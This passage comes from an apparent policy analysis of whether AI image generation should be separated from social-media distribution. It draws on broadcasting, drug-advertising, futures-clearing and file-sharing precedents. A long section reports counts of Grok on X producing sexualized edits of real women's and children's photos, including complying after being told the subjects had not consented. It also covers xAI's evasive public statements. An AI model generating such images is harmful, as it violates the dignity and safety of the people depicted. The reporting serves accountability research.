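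The television rules of 1970 dealt with ownership. The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, recounts their history in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), a survey of American separation rules. She explains that ABC, CBS and NBC decided which programs aired nationally and used that position to get cheap programs and valuable rights from producers. The FCC barred them from selling reruns of their own shows to other stations and from taking a financial interest in shows that independent producers made for them. It loosened the rules in 1991, lost in court in 1992, and ended them in 1995, reasoning that cable, satellite and video recorders had weakened the networks.

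Networks quickly came to own more of their shows after the repeal. Critics cited a count in which networks owned all or part of about one new prime-time series in eight in 1990 and more than three in four by 2002. Some of that rise came from mergers between networks and studios, such as Disney's purchase of ABC in 1996, although the old rules would have made such mergers much less attractive. A network that owns a share of a show has a reason to choose it over a better one. But producing shows in-house may also be cheaper, and the ownership figures don't distinguish between these two reasons.

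The television networks could choose or refuse programs throughout, and the rule changes of 1970 and 1995 affected only their financial reasons for choosing. Of the three cases, this is probably the closest to a feed that ranks its own AI videos against other people's.

### Jimmy Kimmel and the ABC stations

On 15 September 2025 the ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel criticized the political reaction to the killing of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on a podcast that companies could handle the matter "the easy way or the hard way", and encouraged local stations to refuse the show. Within hours Nexstar, which owns a large group of ABC stations, announced it would do so. ABC then suspended the show. Sinclair, another large station owner, said it would not air the show, even if ABC brought it back, unless Kimmel apologized to Kirk's family and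 made a donation.

ABC brought Kimmel back on 23 September. Nexstar and Sinclair, whose ABC stations reached nearly a quarter of American television households, kept the show off those stations until 26 September, then resumed it even though Kimmel had not met Sinclair's demands.

The 1941 rules entitled the stations to refuse. But the stations depended on the FCC for their licenses, and Nexstar also needed the agency's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. Both groups denied acting under government influence. Outsiders have no good way to check those denials, because stations that refuse out of fear look the same as stations that refuse independently.

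Pressure of this kind is an old problem in broadcasting. Langlois describes Texas station owners who had waited three years for the FCC's permission to sell. When the wife of young congressman Lyndon Johnson offered to buy in 1943, the FCC gave permission in 24 days, and Johnson soon stepped in to protect the agency's budget. Officials can use an intermediary's need for favors to influence speech they couldn't lawfully ban. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. A coerced company therefore has grounds to sue, but it may prefer not to while it awaits approval for a merger.

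The case also offers some support for having many intermediaries. When the show returned, most ABC stations carried it at once, so the refusals affected only part of the country, and people there could find clips online. For six days before that, nobody could watch a new episode because of a decision by ABC, the company at the center, although the stations' announcements had helped push ABC to make it.

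Merging generation and distribution would not have solved this. An official who wants a chatbot to stop saying something can press its owner, and a large owner usually needs things from the government. Grok's owner, SpaceX, needs federal licenses for its rockets and satellites. If SpaceX gave in, there would be no separate stations to keep carrying what the official wanted stopped. Independent intermediaries therefore protect speech best when they are numerous and want little from the official threatening them. Two companies that each own dozens of stations meet those conditions far less well than the local broadcasters of 1941 did.

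### Khan's case for separation and her critics

Khan's main concern is a dominant platform that competes with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon, for example, sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, sets the rules for all of them, and can see what sells. Such a company has a conflict of interest, and it can rank its rivals lower or copy their best products.

A regulator can forbid this conduct or take away the motive for it. Khan favors the second and points to the breakup of the telephone company AT&T, where the Justice Department argued that a ban on discrimination would fail as long as the company still gained from discriminating. She distinguishes two kinds of separation:

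- Functional separation lets one owner keep both businesses, but in separate affiliates, and the platform may not favor its own.
- Full structural separation requires different owners and managers.

Khan doubts that functional separation is enough, because it relies on internal barriers to stop one affiliate from using the other's information, and antitrust agencies have often failed to monitor such barriers. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in 1948, when it struck out a plan to auction films theater by theater because judges would have had to supervise the daily details of the business. It is much easier to check who owns a theater than whether an auction was fair.

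She accepts that separation has drawbacks. Two separate companies may each add a markup where a merged company would add only one, and a platform may invest less in products close to its own. Markets also change, so she would have regulators review any separation every two to three years.

Her best-known critics were answering her earlier article about Amazon, but most of their argument applies here too. Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, told a Senate committee that combining stages of production usually helps customers (*Testimony of Thomas W. Hazlett*, 2020). He relies on a 2007 review by the economists Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, which found that most such combinations were efficient for consumers as well as firms. He also points out that broadcasting began with such a combination. In 1920 nobody would buy a radio without stations to listen to, or pay for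 a station without listeners, so Westinghouse started a station to sell its own receivers.

Hazlett questions whether the conflict of interest matters much in practice. Time Warner once owned both television channels and a cable company, which it could have used to favor those channels. It voluntarily gave up the cable company in 2009, which suggests to him that favoritism was worth little. But after 1995, the networks bought into most of their new series as soon as the law allowed it.

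The research he cites measures whether customers get lower prices or better products. A woman in an altered photograph isn't a customer of the company that altered it. Integration may make a picture generator cheaper and better for its users but worse for her, and that outcome would count as a success in studies of consumer prices.

The critics' point about regulators is harder to answer. *The New Trustbusters Are Coming for Big Tech* (Hazlett 2019) draws on the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and uses it for its own benefit. Langlois finds the same in broadcasting. He says FCC licensing favored large incumbents, delayed FM radio and cable, and gave the government control over what stations aired. Khan's own history partly supports the critics. By 1978 the FCC had noticed that satellites might be making its 1970 rules obsolete.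 The Hollywood studios, which benefited from the rules, lobbied to keep them with help from the Reagan administration, and the rules lasted another 17 years.

A plain ownership rule leaves fewer daily decisions for companies to influence, and Khan counts ease of administration among its advantages. But someone still has to decide which companies are dominant and what counts as part of a platform, and companies will lobby over both.

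Her proposal would fit some merged AI products much better than others, because it covers only platforms that compete with the businesses using them. It would fit Google's AI-written answers, which compete with the websites Google lists, and Meta's feed of AI videos, which competes with people who make videos for Instagram. It would be a poor fit for Grok's pictures of undressed women, because the victims don't compete with X.

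### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest American film companies released about one film a week. MGM, among the busiest, distributed 52 in 1939. Breen's staff could read every script, and a theater owner could watch a film before showing it. An AI model makes a picture in seconds at one person's request, and no human could approve each one. So any checkpoint inside a merged product has to be mostly software, and the history of film and broadcasting provides no evidence of how well software performs.

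The content in these cases also differed from non-consensual intimate images. Most of what Breen kept off the screen was lawful, and much of it was worth seeing, such as Italian films about the war. Kimmel's monologue was lawful political speech. Refusing to distribute such content can deprive the public of something valuable, and having more independent distributors mainly helps more speech get through. With non-consensual intimate images, the aim is to let fewer through, and more distributors may mean more places to post them. The end of the Production Code weakened control over content, which matters when it is cited in favor of separation.

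None of these cases has a count of harmful items before and after the change in law. They all come from one country, and in each of them a new technology arrived at about the same time as the change or soon after it. They are better evidence of how separation rules work, and of how companies and officials respond to them, than of how much harm such rules would prevent.

### Separating a model from a feed

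A law that separated AI models from feeds would first have to deal with common ownership. Before March 2025, Musk controlled xAI and X as separate companies, and a law requiring only functional separation would have allowed that arrangement. The law would have to require different owners to give X a manager who could refuse Grok's pictures against Musk's wishes.

A rule separating AI generation from distribution would also have to define the two businesses. Social networks use AI models to rank posts, translate them and look for abuse, so a ban on owning any model would make a feed unworkable. The FCC faced a similar problem in the 1970s. It made telephone companies put data processing into separate subsidiaries, then had to redraw the line because some services combined communications and data processing. Khan suggests a test from the Microsoft antitrust case, based on whether customers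 want to choose the two products separately. People clearly choose image generators separately from social networks. An AI-written answer at the top of a search page is harder to classify, since many users may regard it as part of the search.

The separated feed would then need terms for dealing with generators. If X let users summon Grok in a reply, it would seem fair to let them summon other companies' models too. But equal access would conflict with X's need to be free to block a generator that produces abusive pictures, and a rival it blocked would say that safety was an excuse. Somebody would have to judge those disputes, which would look much like the supervision that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid in 1948.

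Separation would also prevent the host from seeing the prompt. Lawmakers could require generators to send the host information with each picture, such as the prompt and any earlier refusals. That would preserve much of a merged company's advantage, but it would give a second company a record of people's private requests.

A smaller measure would copy the radio rules of 1941 and leave ownership alone. Those rules gave a right of refusal to stations that already existed. A merged product has no equivalent, so the law would have to give that right to somebody else. The obvious choice is the person who posted the photograph. X would have to let users bar Grok from replying to their posts or altering their pictures. That would stop a stranger from altering a photograph by tagging Grok under it, but the stranger could still save a copy and upload it to the chatbot.

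## Evidence from medicine, finance and file sharing

In other industries, companies have found ways around an intermediary, and a court or regulator then had to decide who would take over its duties. Drug makers began advertising to patients as well as to doctors. The cryptocurrency group FTX wanted customers to make trades larger than their deposits without going through a broker. File-sharing programs stopped using the central index that people had used to find songs.

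### Drug makers that advertise to patients

American manufacturers generally have to warn users about the risks of their products, but prescription drugs are an exception. The defense lawyers Rybicki and Sacks (2025) explain in *Using Learned Intermediary* that a drug maker fulfills its duty by warning the prescribing doctor, whom courts call a "learned intermediary" between the maker and the patient.

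The rule assumes that a doctor weighs the risks for each patient. In 1968 a federal appeals court found that no doctor did so at mass polio vaccination clinics, so the vaccine's manufacturer had to warn patients itself. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts put a similar duty on the maker of a birth-control pill, reasoning that women often chose the pill themselves and had few chances to ask a doctor about it.

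The New Jersey Supreme Court extended this reasoning to advertising in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1999). Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive of six hormone capsules that a doctor places under the skin of a woman's arm. Women who had used it said Wyeth had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning any dangers, including possible pain and scarring after removal. Lower courts dismissed their claims, holding that a warning to doctors was enough. The Supreme Court, which had to take the women's account as true at this stage, sent the case back by five votes to two.

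The majority found four reasons behind the old rule. Judges didn't want to come between doctor and patient, doctors rather than patients had made the decisions, drug makers had no good way to reach patients, and the risks were hard to explain to a layperson. Advertising undermined all of these except perhaps the last. Drug makers spent $1.3 billion on it in 1998, so they could reach patients. Doctors also had less time to explain. In a 1997 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking.

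Under *Perez*, a drug maker that advertises to patients must warn them too, while one that deals only with doctors still needs to warn only the doctors. The doctor still has duties in either case. In the court's example, a diabetic asks for an advertised drug whose maker hasn't warned him of a special danger to diabetics, and his overworked doctor never asks whether he has the disease. A jury could make both pay and decide how much each owes.

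The court also protected advertisers that follow FDA rules. Judges will presume that their warnings were adequate, and the court expected this presumption to settle nearly every such case. The new duty therefore relied on detailed standards that a regulator had already written.

Other states have barely followed. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2022), a man alleged that he had a stroke less than two hours after taking Cialis. He argued that a drug maker that advertises to the public should have to warn the public. The judges refused to create that exception. They said that only New Jersey had it and that nobody had relied on *Perez* since, and they cited refusals in Texas and Arizona.

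In 2007, West Virginia's highest court went further than New Jersey's and declined to adopt the learned intermediary rule at all. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2008) attributed that decision largely to the surge in drug advertising. But by 2022, according to the Washington Supreme Court, every state had the rule in some form. A bill in the Washington State Legislature, *An Act Relating to the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription products* (2002), would have added an exception for advertised drugs to state law, which still had none 20 years later.

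The Washington judges stressed that nobody can lawfully get Cialis without a prescription. An advertisement may change what a patient asks for, but a doctor still decides whether to prescribe it, and state law requires the doctor to use independent judgment. The doctor also knows the patient's history, which the manufacturer doesn't. A patient can still sue the manufacturer for failing to warn the doctor adequately, or the doctor for failing to pass the warning on. One justice agreed with the result but objected to the assumption that ordinary people can't understand drug risks even when someone explains them plainly.

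This reasoning is stronger on doctors' legal duties than on their behavior. The judges found the medical research on advertising equivocal and relied on the legal duty instead. The New Jersey court had quoted reports of patients who "begged and berated" doctors for the diet drugs fen-phen, at a time when doctors couldn't afford to lose patients. An intermediary such as a doctor can keep its veto but become less willing to use it.

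The two courts disagreed about an intermediary under pressure, but in both cases an intermediary was still present. The polio clinics are a closer match for a merged AI product, because no doctor weighed the risks there and the duty to warn went to the manufacturer. When Grok posts an altered photograph under the original, nobody is in the doctor's position. Under the Washington court's reasoning too, a company with no independent professional between it and the public would have trouble claiming that somebody else was responsible for the warning.

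The analogy is limited because a duty to warn protects the person who uses the product. The stranger who asks for the picture knows what he is doing, and warning him does not protect the woman in it. The analogy still holds for how the courts assigned the duty, which depended on whether someone else was really exercising judgment.

Drug makers have since moved beyond advertising. AIS Health's *What Should Pharma Manufacturers Know Before Launching DTC Programs?* describes LillyDirect, Eli Lilly's service for people with obesity, migraine or diabetes, which offers some of the company's drugs through outside online pharmacies. If a drug maker also chose or paid the prescribing doctor, the argument that relies on the doctor's independent judgment would be much harder to defend.

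### FTX's plan to clear trades without brokers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A clearing house stands between the two sides and pays the winner if the loser defaults. It usually collects a deposit, called margin, that covers only part of the possible loss, so it needs some assurance that customers can pay more if the market turns against them.

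In the United States that assurance mostly comes from brokers (formally, futures commission merchants). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, describes the arrangement in its *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order*. A broker guarantees its customers' debts to the clearing house, so it has good reason to check whether they can pay. It must hold capital in proportion to the risks it carries, keep customers' money separate from its own, and warn them about the dangers of trading. If a broker fails, the clearing house can usually draw on a fund that all its member firms pay into.

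LedgerX LLC, a clearing house that did business as FTX US Derivatives, wanted to do without brokers. According to Crowdfund Insider's *LedgerX (FTX US Derivatives) Pulls Clearing Application from CFTC*, FTX had bought it in 2021 and gained its federal registrations. LedgerX already dealt directly with customers, but it had to hold enough collateral to cover everything they could lose. On 6 December 2021 it asked the CFTC for permission to clear trades on margin directly for customers, including retail customers. One other clearing house, ICE NGX, already cleared margined trades directly, but it admitted only participants with a net worth above 5 million Canadian dollars or assets above 25 million.

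LedgerX proposed to replace the broker with software and deposits. In a letter to the regulator, FTX US Derivatives' *Permissibility and Benefits of Direct Clearing Model under the Commodity Exchange Act* (2022), it said it would rely only on the collateral in each account, because information about a customer's wealth, job or credit score might be out of date. It promised to check accounts about once a second, though the CFTC described the interval as 30 seconds. Brokers had to test their ability to meet margin requirements once a week.

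If an account fell below a set level, the software would sell the customer's position 10% at a time. If the account fell below a second, lower level, trading firms that had agreed in advance would take over the whole position. LedgerX would cover further losses from a $250 million fund of its own money, and other customers would not have to contribute.

The planned margins for a bitcoin contract were 20% of its value to open a position and 15% to keep it. Suppose a customer takes a $10,000 position, deposits $2,000, and the price falls by 6%. The position is now worth $9,400 and the deposit has shrunk to $1,400, just under 15% of that value, so the software starts selling. If the price fell by 65% before the software could sell anything, the loss would be $6,500, and the deposit would cover $2,000 of it. The customer's broker would normally have to cover the other $4,500, but under this plan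 the trading firms and the fund would, because customers owed nothing beyond their deposits.

The 65% figure comes from CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and its own clearing house. In a letter with the same title as the notice it answered, *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order* (2022), CME argued that margins should cover a fall of that size if no broker stood behind the customer. It also compared LedgerX's fund with the more than $173 billion in capital and other resources that American brokers held. This exaggerates the gap, because the brokers' money supports a whole industry, while LedgerX was asking to start with digital assets.

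A real default supports CME's argument better. A wealthy individual who traded without a broker defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing, a European clearing house, and the loss used up about 60% of its commodities default fund. Nasdaq Clearing had checked its members to some extent, while LedgerX planned to skip such checks.

CME Group also warned that automatic sales in a falling market could push prices down further and that traders might set off such sales to profit from them. The brokers' trade association, FIA, raised concerns about conflicts of interest and the protection of customers' money. Both stood to lose business if LedgerX succeeded, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

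The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), one of the supporters, pointed out that about 96% of trading in crypto derivatives took place outside the United States, much of it on lightly regulated platforms that dealt directly with customers. A refusal could therefore leave American brokers in place while most of the trading went on without them. The same problem arises with AI, since a strict rule for one company's image generator may send some of its users to a less careful company.

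Many customer protections applied by law to brokers, so they would lapse if no broker took part. The CFTC asked the public whether LedgerX should have to take on each of them, from risk warnings and monthly statements to limits on investing customers' money. The duty to segregate customers' collateral would also lapse. LedgerX's registration protected the collateral in a different way, and the CFTC asked whether that would be enough once customers traded on margin. The duties of an intermediary therefore pass to the company that replaces it only if someone rewrites them, even when that company does the same work.

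The CFTC never finished doing so. LedgerX's lawyers withdrew the request on 11 November 2022, and the CFTC's *LedgerX Withdraws Clearing Application* (2022) confirms that it had not approved the plan. FX News Group's *CFTC confirms withdrawal of LedgerX clearing application* (2022) reports that in the same week FTX US and several of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy and Sam Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive of the FTX group. LedgerX itself was still operating, and on 15 November it filed changes to its clearing rules with the CFTC in *Commission Regulation 40.6(a)* (2022).

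LedgerX never got permission to carry out the plan, so the collapse didn't test it. But the collapse does make the objection about conflicts of interest look more serious. A broker's guarantee comes from a separate company, which may survive when the clearing house or its owner is in trouble. Under the plan, LedgerX would have run the market, decided when to sell customers' positions, and provided most of the guarantee itself.

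The timing also favored the public, because LedgerX needed permission before it could start. Critics had months to examine the design while no customer was exposed to it. X needed no comparable permission before it let Grok post pictures in replies.

### From Napster's index to Grokster's software

Napster, which Shawn Fanning founded in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Each user's computer sent a list of its music files to Napster's server, which matched people who wanted a song with people who had it. The song then went from one user's computer to the other's without passing through Napster. More than 80 million people had registered by February 2001.

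When record companies sued, Napster could hope for protection from a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that the maker of a video recorder, Sony, wasn't liable for customers' illegal copying as long as the recorder had substantial lawful uses. But as Zittrain explains, the federal appeals court distinguished a product from a service. Sony couldn't do anything about a recorder it had already sold, while Napster handled every search on its own server and could block individual files.

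The appeals court required Napster to do everything feasible to block an infringing file once the record companies had identified it, but not to look for such files itself. Users allegedly got around the filter by changing the names of songs. The trial judge, aiming to get infringement "down to zero", ordered Napster to keep transfers switched off until its filter worked. Napster eventually shut down, and its name went to a licensed music service.

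By then programmers had removed the index. In March 2000 two employees of a small company owned by America Online released Gnutella, which passed each search from one user's computer to the next and needed no central server. America Online withdrew the program the next day over legal concerns. Within a week other programmers had worked out how Gnutella operated and released their own versions, even though America Online had done everything a court could have asked of it.

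Grokster offered a later program of this kind. Two lower courts ruled in the company's favor because it learned of particular infringements only after releasing the software, when it could no longer do anything about them. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned those rulings. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The evidence against Grokster included advertising aimed at former Napster users, income from ads inside the software, and the lack of any filter, which would not have been enough by itself to establish liability.

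The ruling put a duty on Grokster as a company, and the company closed. Its program kept working on every computer that already had it, and people could still get similar programs elsewhere. Zittrain judged the practical effect on infringement "negligible".

He forecast in 2006 that copyright owners would turn next to software developers. They might ask developers to write programs that could be recalled or changed after installation. They might also ask courts to make operating-system and security companies disable other people's programs, since automatic updates already gave those companies access to millions of computers.

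Zittrain opposed such orders. He expected users to avoid automatic updates if governments began using them for enforcement. He also thought broad liability would hurt the wrong developers. Large companies could afford lawyers and anonymous programmers could ignore the law, but a law-abiding developer with little money would give up. One of his examples was LOCKSS, a system much like a file-sharing network that libraries use to preserve documents.

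His case for restraint depended partly on the kind of harm. He argued that copyright infringement injures nobody physically and that some disruption to the music business might be useful. Neither point applies well to intimate pictures of a woman who never agreed to them, so his argument is a weaker reason for restraint toward a company that makes them.

### Dispersal and absorption

In file sharing, the control point disappeared when its functions moved onto users' computers, so a plaintiff could win in court and find nobody able to carry out the order. When AI generation and distribution merge, the control point disappears into the company that owns the generator. That company can carry out the whole order, but no other company can step in if it refuses or does the job badly.

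So Napster, which handled every search itself, is a better guide to Grok on X than Grokster is. With both Napster and Grok, users can try new wording to get past a filter, and a court can order the company to turn the feature off until the filter works. The comparison with file sharing therefore indicates that the law can reach merged AI products, and Grokster is not evidence against this.

The closer AI counterpart to Grokster is a model that people download and run at home. Tough enforcement against merged companies may drive some users to such models, as Napster's legal troubles helped inspire Gnutella. But Grokster's program both found songs and helped deliver them, while a downloaded model only makes pictures. Anyone who wants an audience still has to upload the picture somewhere, so if only generation moved to users' own computers, the host would again act as a check. That check would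 not cover pictures that people keep or send privately.

### Where each duty landed

| | Where the duty landed | What made it enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Drug advertising in New Jersey | On the maker, alongside the doctor | Patients could sue a company with money, and FDA rules supplied a standard |
| Drug advertising elsewhere | On the doctor, once the maker has given an adequate warning | Doctors control prescriptions and can be sued for malpractice |
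| FTX's clearing plan | Undecided when LedgerX withdrew | LedgerX needed approval before it could start |
| Napster | On the company that ran the index | A court could have the service switched off |
| Grokster | On the company, for promoting infringement | A court could reach the company but not the installed software |

Duties were most effective where the responsible company still controlled its product and an authority could withhold something the company needed. Grokster had lost control of its product. Wyeth, LedgerX and Napster still had control of theirs, but the authorities acted at very different speeds. Norplant users began suing in 1995 and waited until 1999 for a ruling on whether Wyeth owed them a warning, and the cause of their injuries was still undecided then.

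Damages on that schedule would do little for the woman in the altered photograph, who needs the picture gone within hours, though they might make the company more careful with the next person's photograph. An order like Napster's would work faster because it stops the feature for everyone while the company repairs it, but the court would have to specify how well the filter must work. The New Jersey judges could refer to FDA rules that covered even the type size in a drug advertisement. The Napster judge had no such standard and demanded zero infringement, which a company can most easily achieve by shutting the service down, ending its lawful uses too.

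## Measurements of Grok on X

X did not need anyone's permission to release Grok's image tools, so most of what outsiders know about the images comes from people who counted them after they appeared.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of a privacy investigation, distinguishes three versions of Grok: a chatbot inside X, a standalone app and website, and an account called @Grok that replies when somebody tags it in a thread. Pictures from the chatbot and the app stay private unless the user shares a link, while those @Grok posts in a public thread are immediately public.

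xAI let @Grok make pictures in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it brought in a new model, Grok Imagine, which kept the face in an edited photograph closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took the user to Grok's own website, and from there they could post the result back to X.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she noticed users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

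People usually tagged Grok under someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok over the last week of December and New Year's Day. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for a picture.

### Five counts

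Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the pictures. Reuters watched requests for ten minutes. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the @Grok account for 24 hours, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported her result. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used posts that an analytics company had gathered for The New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published the fifth count in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

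| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in underwear, bikinis or other minimal clothing | 53% of the sample |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | 102 requests to put people in bikinis | Whether Grok complied | At least 21 in full and 7 in part |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images on the @Grok account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
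| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, extrapolated to 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65%, extrapolated to 3 million |

The totals of 3 million and 1.8 million images are extrapolations from samples, and software did most of the sorting in those samples. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The center's classifier scored 95% on F1, a measure that falls when software flags harmless images or misses sexualized ones. Bouchaud used a Google model and checked 100 images by hand.

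The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes largely from what each group counted. The lower figure covers only women, and the Times journalists meant it to be conservative. The higher one adds men and children and covers two more days. Bouchaud's sample gives a rough check on the Times's figure of 41%. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in that sample, so about 43% of all its images showed a woman dressed that way.

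Reuters counted 28 pictures in ten minutes, or about 170 an hour, which is a fortieth of the rate Oh found three days later. Reuters counted only requests for bikinis and said it couldn't determine the full scale of the surge. Most of the requests it tallied also disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Its count is more useful for measuring how often Grok complied, which was in at least a quarter of cases, than how many pictures there were.

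The most quoted number is the center's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children. It is based on 101 images in the sample, and staff checked each by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives a separate estimate of about 9,900 for cartoon images of children.

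Bouchaud found that 2% of images, or about 400, showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. That figure includes children in ordinary clothes, so it shouldn't be compared with the center's count of 101. Bouchaud reviewed this group by hand and found 30 images of young girls or women in minimal clothing. A few of the children in the sample looked younger than five.

### Sexualized and illegal

None of these groups counted illegal images. The center counted images of anyone in swimwear, and it had neither the prompts nor the original photographs. Its count of 3 million therefore includes images of people who edited their own pictures, people who were already wearing a bikini, and people who don't exist. The researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, so their figure of 23,338 is not an estimate of how much of it Grok made.

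Some of the output was probably illegal. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse imagery, examined pictures that dark web users said they had made with Grok and judged them unlawful. Nonsexual images can also be illegal. Bouchaud's sample included Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, which France and Germany restrict.

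The requests would be a better guide to consent. *Grok’d*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images from 7 January. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualized. But the group selected only abusive requests, so these figures describe the abuse, not how common it was.

The company should have the best numbers, since it holds every prompt. The Canadian commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes. X Corp. replied that, by 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse or non-consensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the standalone app. Whether xAI had not built the means to count or preferred not to, the regulator did not benefit from the company's greater access to data.

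### The restrictions and later tests

xAI told the commissioner that it began investigating on 28 December, when it learned what Grok was producing. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The first restriction came on 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), when X limited @Grok's pictures to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

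According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked altered photographs of real people in revealing clothing worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they are illegal. By 19 March, xAI had also restricted Grok Imagine on the standalone website and app to paying subscribers.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that on X itself, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of this drop came before X announced its second restriction, so probably either X had already changed its filters or paying users were asking for different things.

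The number of such pictures must have fallen further than their share. Verified users made 22% of all images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the number of pictures of people in minimal clothing fell by roughly 95%. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

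X was slower to remove older pictures. On 15 January, 29 of the center's 101 images of children were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Red Hot Cyber reports that some images remained available through direct links after X removed the posts.

The standalone product changed much less. AI Forensics could still make sexualized images of people with Grok on 20 January. In later tests, Reuters reporters told the chatbot that the people in the photographs had not consented, or that the pictures would humiliate them. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that the chatbot continued to comply with their requests, while the public account no longer produced as many sexualized images.

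In June 2026, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexual images and videos of real women who had not agreed to them. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the women included celebrities and an American elected official. Wired searched for bad examples, so its findings show that the restrictions failed in this version of the product, but not how often.

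The Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings that month. He accepted that the companies now had several layers of safeguards but found they had not shown that the safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI refused his request to suspend Grok Imagine until it could show this. It did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits.

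Dufresne also said the company had told him it had cut the numbers by 50% (*Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules*, 2026). This is a far smaller drop than the one on the public account in January, so the figure presumably covers the private versions too. If so, much of the problem remained where outsiders couldn't see it.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 consists of examples and complaints, with no counts comparable to January's. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) also describes a New York Times experiment that found people on X sharing abuse images that authorities had already flagged, which hash matching is designed to catch.

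The counts may be missing partly because researchers lack access. Oliver Marsh heads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated systems. He says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into such images.

### What xAI and X said

The company's account changed over the year. In early January, xAI answered Reuters's questions about sexualized images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". X and xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" were to blame for getting around the safeguards with harmless-looking words, and argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate.

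In late November, after Oregon and Virginia had sued, X called protecting children "non-negotiable" and said it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, contrasts these statements with the weeks the company took to get the situation under control.

The claim about adversarial users is probably true of some requests, but it doesn't explain the scale. AI Forensics found that users didn't need to circumvent anything, because simple, direct prompts worked. In one thread, Grok generated an image of a sexual act that a user had described in detail under a photograph a teenager had posted of herself.

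xAI had warnings, too. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was among those that wrote to it in August 2025, and its director told Reuters that they had called the image tool a nudification tool "waiting to be weaponized". The company launched Grok Imagine in July 2025 but didn't finish its privacy impact assessment until March 2026, according to Mondaq. BetaKit also mentions a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who claims the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

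The same company reports suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such tips. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to the center, xAI's tips nearly always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless. On this record, a merged company is poor at reporting abuse material made with its own product, though an independent host might not have reported Grok's pictures any better.

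### How much the merger added

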